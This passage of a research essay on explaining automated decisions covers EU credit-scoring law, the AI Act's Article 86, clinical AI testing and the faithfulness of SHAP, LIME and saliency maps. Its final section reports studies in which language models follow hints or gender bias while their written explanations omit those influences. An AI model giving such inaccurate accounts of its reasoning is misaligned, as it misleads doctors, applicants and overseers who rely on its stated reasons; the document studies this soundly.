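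CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The appeal court found that CK could not understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but this explained little about why she had been refused a phone. It gave her no further information after the ruling. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, held that the company had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

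The information she had received also seemed to be wrong, because it showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Viennese court asked an expert what the company should disclose. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the company's explanation was accurate.

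The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The word "actually" excludes both a general account of how such scores work and a plausible but false account of her score. Whether explanation software can avoid producing false accounts is a separate problem. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, an article on the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen, likewise takes the judgment to mean that abstract explanations and general principles are not sufficient.

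Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. One example of an explanation that might do better, given in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

An invented scoring rule shows what this adds. Every customer starts with 560 points. The scoring company adds 60 for three years at the same address and subtracts 80 for living in a postcode with many unpaid bills. The phone operator accepts anyone with at least 560. A woman who has lived for one year in such a postcode scores 480. Two more years at her address would bring her to 540, and the operator would still refuse her. In a different postcode she would score 560 and get the phone. The useful explanation is that the operator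 refused her because of her postcode and that waiting would not have helped. She could work this out from a rule with two factors, but would struggle to with two hundred. With that explanation, she can check whether the company has the right postcode, or argue that her neighbours' unpaid bills are not evidence of whether she pays her own.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's objection was reasonable in principle, since a company that publishes its exact scoring method reveals it to competitors. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides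 how much the person may see.

This stops a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret. But the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weights, and describes the ruling as a first step. Someone who wants the weights may face a long dispute, even over a very small contract like CK's.

Most explanations don't need to reach that point. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple account of the process and the personal data involved, so they can avoid disclosing any technical details. The postcode example supports this advice, because the woman can learn what decided her case without learning that it lowered her score by exactly 80 points. But a company might also use the advice to say as little as possible, and the applicant would again have to complain to find out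 what it had left out.

### When a person really does decide

If the loan officer reads the file and makes up his own mind, the automated-decision rules may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for this situation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

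The woman with the bleed would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. If her sepsis alert is high-risk only because it is a medical device, it falls under Annex I, and Article 86 covers only Annex III systems. A patient whom a high-risk triage system sent to the back of the emergency department queue could be entitled to an explanation. Two patients in the same hospital may therefore have different rights because of a legal classification that neither could be expected to know about.

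Article 86 also leaves unclear how much the system must have influenced the decision. The article requires only that the decision be made "on the basis of" the output, but the accompanying recital, a statement of the law's purpose reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes a decision "based mainly upon" it. If a loan officer gave the score a third of the weight, the decision arguably meets the first description but not the second. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a case like CK's would fall under the GDPR instead.

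Judging by its wording, the Omnibus postponed only the high-risk requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 would therefore apply from August 2, 2026, the date *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed.

A refused applicant may still find it hard to use the right before December 2027. Article 86 refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its model is not yet legally high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

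The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces Article 111, under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so if a bank installed its credit model in March 2026 and never changes its design significantly, the exemption, read literally, also covers Article 86 and could last as long as the model does. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the systems don't change.

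*The Right to Explanation* (2025), in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, finds that Article 86 has innovative potential but structural weaknesses in enforceability and accountability. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs has already published a manual on the right for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), which includes guidance on how to answer a request for an explanation.

### The user has to pass the reasons on

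A request for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is difficult to answer if nobody in the organisation knows the reasons for the decision. Suppose a triage system recommends a low priority for a man with chest pain. The nurse agrees, and he waits four hours. He later asks for an explanation. The hospital can describe the system's role from its procedures, but to explain the main elements of the decision, it needs to know both the nurse's reasons and how the software produced its recommendation. Only the nurse knows whether she examined him or simply accepted the recommendation. If her screen showed only a priority, she cannot say that the system put most weight on his age and normal pulse, so the more she relied on the recommendation, the less of the decision the hospital can explain.

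Because of the affected person's right, the organisation therefore needs reasons for individual cases in practice, even though Article 13 does not clearly oblige the provider to supply them. A careful hospital would make them a condition of purchase. The hospital might lawfully send the man reasons that the nurse had never seen, as with refusal letters under American credit law. Those reasons would satisfy his request, but they would come too late for the nurse to notice that a normal pulse was a poor reason to make him wait.

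British guidance gives the most attention to the user's role in explaining decisions. The United Kingdom has left the EU but kept its own version of the GDPR. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the user who applies a system's results an "implementer". The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, part of its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, allows software to deliver the explanation if the decision is fully automated. Otherwise, a person must explain the result to whoever it affects.

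The ICO says organisations must train implementers to use the results responsibly and fairly. The training should cover the basics of machine learning and the limitations of automated decision support, and encourage staff to treat a system as an aid to their judgement, not a replacement for it. The ICO also tells organisations to explain statistical output in everyday language, using text, graphics or summary tables. Like the FDA, it recommends putting the most relevant information first.

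The guidance may change, because in July 2026 it still carried a notice that the ICO was reviewing it in light of the Data (Use and Access) Act, a recent British statute. Its division of labour makes sense whatever the review decides. General training would help the triage nurse to doubt a recommendation and to speak plainly to the patient, but she could not learn from it why this man received a low priority. She depends on the software's own explanation for that, so the ICO tells organisations that use a "black box" model to make sure any added explanation technique represents the system's behaviour reliably and accurately.

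## Can continuous quality checks take the place of explanations?

Quality checks can show whether a system deserves confidence in general, which is one thing people hope to learn from explanations. But a doctor can't use them to tell whether a particular alert is wrong, and they work poorly when outcomes arrive late or depend on what the doctor did. How much these limits matter is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no shift towards either side over time.

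### The case for testing

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Their justification is that patients who take these drugs do better. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge AI by the same standard. Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the leading figure in the camp that puts accuracy first. The other camp follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

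Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A doctor who has to choose between a convincing explanation and good results from testing should therefore prefer the results.

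London adds that preferring explainable software can harm patients. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes his warning about undiagnosed disease and unnecessary tests. Suppose an opaque sepsis model catches 85% of cases and an explainable one catches 80% (invented figures). In a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year, choosing the explainable model would mean missing 50 more cases annually.

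London's argument only works if the hospital has to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between the two, and Blackman and Veerapen report computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that complex models are not necessarily more accurate than ones people can read. Where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, the argument gives no reason to reject the readable one.

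In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They doubt that existing techniques can explain individual decisions reliably enough to justify acting on them, and recommend rigorous validation instead. Their objection would weaken if better techniques appeared.

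In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor may justifiably believe a system's output if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow the process. A high test score is not enough to make a system reliable in this sense. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would fail the standard, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

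Durán and Jongsma also argue that software built to explain an opaque model is itself opaque. A second program might, for example, draw a coloured map over a photograph of a mole to show what led a diagnostic model to suspect skin cancer. The doctor can't see how either program works, so she has to take the map on trust as well. The map may still be right, but somebody must test the explanations too. The argument doesn't apply to a model simple enough for the doctor to read directly.

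Even so, Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to treat a patient, and that she must still deliberate. The duty doctor may have good grounds to believe the sepsis alert and still need to decide whether to give antibiotics first or call the surgeon.

### Is software like a drug?

Blackman and Veerapen discuss two objections to the comparison with lithium. One is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she is weighing, so she can hold back if her patient's age or ethnic group hardly appeared in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with opaque software by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That is true, and she needs only system-level information to do it. But she will compare only the characteristics that occur to her, and a model may depend on something else, such as how often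 the nurses on a ward take blood.

The other objection is that a drug's measured effect usually carries over from one hospital to the next, while a model's accuracy may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen attribute this to problems with the algorithm and its training data that transparent development would reveal, and they point out that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. They are right that an explanation would not have improved the lighting. But a description of the training data would not have revealed the conditions in that hospital either, so someone had to try the model there. The drug analogy therefore supports testing software wherever and for as long as people use it, not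 just once before it goes on sale.

### Accurate advice and the decisions people make with it

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, accuracy does not settle the question, because the final decision also depends on whether the user relies on the advice appropriately. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants given advice that was 86% accurate were no better at spotting fake hotel reviews than people without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the advice contradicted it.

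An explanation would not necessarily help. Buijsman concedes that most experiments with current explanation methods found little or no improvement in people's decisions. He suspects that the methods failed to give participants any real understanding, since participants were no better at predicting what the system would do next. He may be right, but a hospital can only buy explanation methods that exist. His defence also makes it hard to say what result would count against explanations.

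His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An accuracy figure does not give a refused loan applicant the reasons she needs to contest the decision. A developer who learns that a model fails for some group of patients also needs to find out why before trying to fix it. Sometimes the errors alone reveal the cause, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and even with a correct diagnosis, the developer may have no remedy except to retrain the model on different data.

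According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues consider accuracy sufficient for decisions about current patients, and think the best reason to demand explanations is to improve care for future ones. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) gives explanations a larger role, arguing that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of medical AI and that explanations are the main protection against this.

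Buijsman would not ban unexplained software. He grants that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these difficulties, nobody can object to its outcomes. But he would rather use the software differently, so that people can explain their decisions without referring to it. One sepsis system proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. For the woman on the surgical ward, it might suggest measuring her haemoglobin. A sharp fall would point to bleeding, for reasons any doctor understands.

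In two of his other examples, the software and the person work separately. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. A health insurer could let software approve straightforward claims and pass the rest to an employee who decides without seeing its score. The employee could then explain any rejection to the claimant.

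These designs reduce the need for explanations but don't remove it. If the sepsis software never suggests the haemoglobin test, the doctor may not think of bleeding, and she has no recommendation to question. A hospital would still have to check how often the software fails to suggest a test it should have.

### How to run the checks

If a hospital relies on quality checks for its sepsis software, the software should log every score with the input data, time and model version so that reviewers can reconstruct what it did. The reviewers then draw a random sample of patients, including some for whom no alert fired, because reviewing only alerts would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. The hospital can review extra cases from a small group of patients it is worried about, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall figure.

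Next, someone has to establish which patients had sepsis and when it began. Two doctors might independently judge this from each patient's record after discharge, with a third settling disagreements. The doctors should not see the software's score, which could sway them. They need the starting time because even a correct alert is useless if it fires after the ward has begun treatment.

The hospital can then calculate the software's sensitivity and positive predictive value, both for all patients and for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, ward or type of operation.

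Checking calibration requires comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the condition actually occurred. Suppose the software gave 200 patients a probability of sepsis between 70% and 80%, and 90 of them (45%) had it. A doctor who took the displayed figures literally would have been much too confident, even if the software had ranked the patients in the right order.

All this takes weeks, but the hospital can monitor the incoming data every day. If the laboratory replaces its lactate analyser and the average result jumps overnight, the software is now receiving data unlike the data it learned from. This is a reason to investigate, though the change may be harmless. A change in what the readings mean is harder to spot. For example, a new surgical technique might make a fast pulse on the second day less worrying than before. The pulse readings would look the same, and only the reviewed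 cases would show that the software was now overestimating the risk.

Finally, the hospital should decide in advance which results will make it act. It might investigate when sensitivity in any group falls below 75%, and switch off the alerts for that group if it falls below 60%. It should also name a person with the authority to do this, because a committee that likes the software may keep delaying. However, a threshold that is very easy to cross will raise more false alarms. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

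Buijsman's objection suggests that the hospital should also record what the doctor did after each alert and whether it was the right decision. Otherwise the reviewers could report for years that the software is accurate while doctors dismiss its correct alerts.

### A fault that the average hides

An invented example shows why checking each group separately can matter a great deal. A hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 95% of them are right. Patients recovering from bowel surgery account for 2% of the recommendations. After a change in surgical practice, accuracy for these patients falls to 60%, while it stays the same for everyone else.

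| Patients | Recommendations a month | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| After bowel surgery | 200 | 10 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 490 | 490 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 570 |

Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.3%. If the hospital audits 500 random cases a month, it should expect 25 errors before the change and 28 or 29 after it. But chance alone would make the count vary between about 16 and 34 in most months, so nobody would notice the increase. The hospital would have to review about 8,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall from the 95% standard.

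Among patients who have had bowel surgery, wrong recommendations have risen from 10 a month to 80. Reviewers checking a sample of 100 of these patients would find about 40 errors, compared with about 5 if nothing had changed. The margin of error on the new accuracy figure is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the sample would clearly show that something has gone wrong.

The random audit did contain a clue. About ten of its 500 cases would be patients after bowel surgery, and the software would be wrong about four of them instead of the usual none or one. A hospital could look for such clues by splitting every audit into small groups. But if it examined 50 groups of ten each month, there would be a 44% chance that at least one group contained three or more errors even though the software was working normally. The hospital could use such small counts to decide where to take a larger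 sample, but they are poor grounds for switching anything off.

The hospital also has to think of checking bowel surgery patients as a group. Explanations can help with this, because doctors on the surgical ward who see the reasons for alerts may notice that many alerts depend on a fast pulse that pain would account for. One of those doctors could then tell the auditors which 100 patients to review.

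### When a deployed system falls short

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that testing is useful but can come late. The independent validation that found a sensitivity of 33% covered about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It also measured the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

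The team established this by counting outcomes, and explanations could not have provided those numbers. However, a list of reasons might have raised doubts earlier. If doctors had seen "antibiotics already ordered" among the main reasons for an alert, they would have had a good hint that the model was detecting what they already suspected. Hospitals across the country had installed the model before the validation appeared in 2021.

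The FDA does not make hospitals repeat such studies, because it regulates the companies that make devices. Those companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy among patients after bowel surgery might never be recognized as any of these. Two FDA documents from 2025 concern monitoring AI devices after release, but neither requires anyone to monitor a sepsis alert. In January, the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged developers to plan how they would monitor performance. In September, it asked the public how best to measure the devices' performance in actual use, including what should trigger a closer look.

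The FDA's policy on planned updates is more definite. Normally, a developer that makes a significant change to a device needs a new FDA review. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the developer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks.

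For example, the developer of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain the model every year on records from new hospitals. It could commit to releasing each new version only if sensitivity stays above 80% overall and in every listed group of patients. A version that missed the target for one of those groups, such as patients who had had bowel surgery, could not be released under the plan. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults, the developer also could not use the plan to start selling it for children.

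This policy requires developers to test each planned change, which is much better than relying on the original result indefinitely. But it applies only to regulated devices. Some software is exempt from device regulation because doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, and its developers may change the model without meeting this requirement. Doctors then have to rely on their own review to catch any errors the update introduces.

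### Late, altered and missing outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late to be of much use in continuous quality checks. A hospital that uses software to predict heart attacks over the next five years can't fully check this year's predictions until five years have passed. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times. The hospital can check an earlier sign instead, such as whether patients with high risk scores develop chest pain within a year, but that measures how well the software predicts chest pain rather than heart attacks.

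Acting on a correct recommendation can also destroy the evidence that it was correct. Suppose software flags 100 patients as at risk of deteriorating, and 50 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases. The records now show that only 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the software appears to have been right 20% of the time when the correct figure is 50%. Its apparent accuracy falls as the doctors prevent more cases. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may start to rate such patients as fairly low-risk and stop flagging them.

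*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in greatest danger.

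An ordinary accuracy check would not have caught this, because the test records contained the same pattern as the training records. The researchers caught it because they could read one of their models and see how it treated asthma. This is probably the best example of an explanation doing something that testing could not. Defenders of testing reply that the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. They think a hospital should use software only for the exact decision it was tested on. That would have prevented the harm, provided someone had realised that predicting deaths under usual care and deciding who needs care were different tasks, which the researchers realised by reading the model.

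Lenders face a simpler version of the problem, because they find out whether an applicant repays only if they lend to her. If a model wrongly rejects 200 good applicants a month, the lender will never have repayment records for them. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse, and accept some losses in return for the information. A hospital could run new software for a month without showing doctors its scores, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Treatment would still affect those outcomes, but the software would not influence the treatment. Once the alerts are in use and seem to work, withholding them for a random group of patients is much harder to defend.

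Rare cases are also hard to check because there are too few of them. If reviewers check 100 patients and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, they need about 300 patients without an error. A hospital that sees five patients a month with an unusual immune disorder would need five years to reach 300. The problem is more extreme in aviation, where an airline cannot wait for collisions to learn whether its collision warnings are reliable.

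The patients for whom the software's performance is hardest to check are therefore often the ones whose doctor has most reason to ask why it made its recommendation. Five such patients a month are too few cases to establish a useful track record, so she has to judge the recommendation on its merits. An explanation gives her something to judge, provided that it states the real reason for the recommendation.

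### Staff time and updates

In principle a hospital could have both explanations and checks, but they compete for the same people's time. Suppose it reviews 600 cases a month, and two doctors spend ten minutes on each. That takes 200 hours. Suppose also that its software makes 10,000 recommendations, and that a user needs 20 seconds to read each explanation and another minute to compare it with the patient. That takes about 222 hours. (All these figures are invented, and a hospital with fewer alerts would spend much less time on explanations.)

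The hospital can also schedule chart reviews for quiet periods and give them to a few trained people, while explanations take up the duty doctor's time even during a night shift, when she has other patients to see. An administrator who wants to save money may be tempted to cut the reviews, since nobody on the ward would notice for months. But doctors would then be reading the software's explanations without anyone knowing how accurate the software was.

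Updates make this harder. After a year on the surgical ward, the duty doctor may have learned that an alert is usually false when it depends mainly on lactate and the patient has just had a bowel operation. Then the developer retrains the model on more surgical patients and corrects the fault. The explanations still list lactate first, so the doctor keeps dismissing these alerts, although most of them are now right.

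An update also makes the previous year's quality checks out of date, because they describe a model that the hospital no longer uses. The reviewers can start a new sample the next morning, but they won't have an answer for a month or two. The doctor may not know that anything has changed. The developer could add a short notice to the first few alerts after the update, explaining that the software now treats lactate differently in patients who have had bowel surgery and giving the new rate of false alarms for them. The hospital can supply that rate only if somebody has tested the new version on these patients.

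## Do the explanations describe what the system did?

Explanations often describe only part of what the system did. A rule or score that people can read may show exactly how the system reached its output. Most other explanations are approximations, and researchers have found some that had little connection to the system.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, even if a different explanation would sound more sensible. Suppose a sepsis alert lists rising lactate as the reason. The duty doctor will probably find this convincing, because lactate does rise in sepsis. But the software may have responded to how often the nurses had taken the patient's pulse that night. The doctor would then repeat the lactate test, confirm the result and trust the alert more, even though lactate played no part in it.

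An explanation that looks right to doctors may not describe what the software did. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a sepsis study in which doctors ranked the key measurements themselves before they saw the software's explanation. Close agreement between the two lists would show that the explanation was plausible, but the software could have used something else.

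### Where the reasons come from

Some systems need no separate explanation. The fixed-rule sepsis alert that TREWS replaced let anyone look up which criteria a patient had met. A credit score that adds and subtracts points can be checked the same way.

For more complicated models, developers usually add a second program to explain the output. Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for the output. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real patient, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME therefore explains the simple model, which may not match the original. The copies are also partly random, and *Explainable Machine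 Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a different set can produce a different explanation for the same patient.

For images, software can calculate how much the score for a finding would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colour the most influential pixels. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that the resulting heat map does not show whether a coloured area counted for or against the finding.

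A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output, such as "there would have been no alert if lactate had been below 2.5". The developer can check this by rerunning the model with the lower value. But a true counterfactual can still leave out a lot, since a slower pulse might also have prevented the alert. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats finding a valid counterfactual and faithfully explaining the current answer as different abilities, and warns against combining them in a single score.

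Software can also show similar past cases. The model that made the recommendation often selects these cases too, so a doctor may be wrong to treat them as independent support. *Interpretable multimodal deep learning for real-time pan-tissue pan-disease pathology search* describes a tool that uses one classifier both to diagnose an image and to search for similar ones. A pathologist who thinks the diagnosis is wrong should not trust the search results either.

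A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write the reasons for a recommendation in ordinary sentences. It can explain its own recommendation or another model's. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) studies the second case, examining whether written explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care are consistent with the attribution scores. If the scores misrepresent how the model made its prediction, an explanation consistent with them would too.

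### Dividing the credit for a risk score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an attribution method that the survey of clinical systems lists repeatedly in critical care. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players in a game and the prediction as the payout they share.

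To calculate a Shapley value, reveal the features to the model one at a time and record how much the risk changes when each one arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For a feature *i* among *n* features, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* runs over every set of features that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the risk the model predicts from only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

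Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate and heart rate. It predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with heart rate alone and 0.60 with both (the figures are invented).

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Heart rate first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

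Lactate gets 0.30 and heart rate gets 0.20. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60.

The 0.30 compares the model's score when the patient's lactate is known with its score when lactate is unknown, so it doesn't show that lowering her lactate would help her. Intravenous fluid might lower her lactate, and therefore the score, while she continued to bleed. The explanation also doesn't show that the model is right, because the shares would add up in the same way if her real risk of sepsis were 0.05.

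The two shares also do not show how the features work together. Lactate alone adds 0.20 and heart rate alone adds 0.10. When both are present, they add another 0.20, which the formula splits equally between them. A doctor who sees "lactate 0.30, heart rate 0.20" cannot tell that 0.20 of the 0.50 total depends on the combination.

The example needs only four risk figures, but a model with 30 features would need more than a billion, so software approximates. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original general-purpose approximation assumes that features are independent of one another. They are not independent in sick patients. Lactate, for example, tends to rise as blood pressure falls, so the approximation may use the model's scores for combinations that hardly any real patient has. The developer must also decide what "not knowing" a feature means,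 usually by filling in values from other patients. A fast pulse would probably get less credit if those values came from other surgical patients, many of whom have a fast pulse, than if they came from the whole hospital.

### What happens when the model is scrambled

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that there is no true attribution to measure these methods against, so researchers have had to test them indirectly.

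*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, describes an influential early test that replaces an image model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. This destroys what the model has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a method may work rather like an edge detector. It could outline the ribs in any chest X-ray, and a radiologist might think the model had examined them.

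Later work was more encouraging. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the model's gradients unmodified do respond to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the right answer. Failing the check is a good reason to distrust a map, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

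Medical researchers often compare heat maps with areas that experts have marked. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* did this for three networks that diagnosed drowning from scans of dead bodies. The median overlaps were 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures measure agreement with the experts, so a low one could mean either that the map misrepresents the network or that it correctly shows the network relying on the wrong area.

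Different attribution methods can also give different reasons for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. This is a problem for an American lender, whose refusal letter must accurately describe the factors the model scored, because the lender has no obvious way to choose between two methods that give different main reasons.

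Recent results are mixed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted the numerical values in 120 cases into bands. With three bands, SHAP's scores typically changed by about 5% of the total credit, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list. Some explanations changed substantially while the prediction did not. With five or more bands, LIME's scores changed no more than they did when LIME was run again. The features at the top of the list stayed in place throughout, which is reassuring for a doctor who reads only the first three, although a stable list can still be wrong.

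*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more direct check. The experimenters obtained SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features and measured the effect. SHAP's importance ratings correlated only moderately with the measured effects (0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the experiment). SHAP showed no significant match with the measured effects on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The figures don't apply directly to a score built on lactate and pulse, because they come from a language model's internal features, but they do show why a developer should test an attribution method on the system it will explain.

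### Reasons written by a language model

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in written explanations. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that did not.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of incomplete explanations. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it again preferred the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

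Other researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model follows the hint, they check whether its explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 medical exam questions and three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 51% of cases, although Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

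A medical record contains hints too. If a nurse has written "probably sepsis" in the notes, a language model might recommend treatment for sepsis and cite the patient's lactate and pulse but not the note. The doctor would think the software had reached the nurse's conclusion independently. The hints in the experiment were blunter, since they stated the correct option, and the rates on a real ward could be much lower.

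*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports much larger numbers for 12 models that have publicly available weights and write out their reasoning before they answer. Among 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7%, and this rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 53.9% when the hint cited a professor's opinion.

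These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A different method of classifying the same responses raised Young's overall figure to 82.6%. Both Young and Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, but Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025, while Young found 74.8%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have changed in the meantime.

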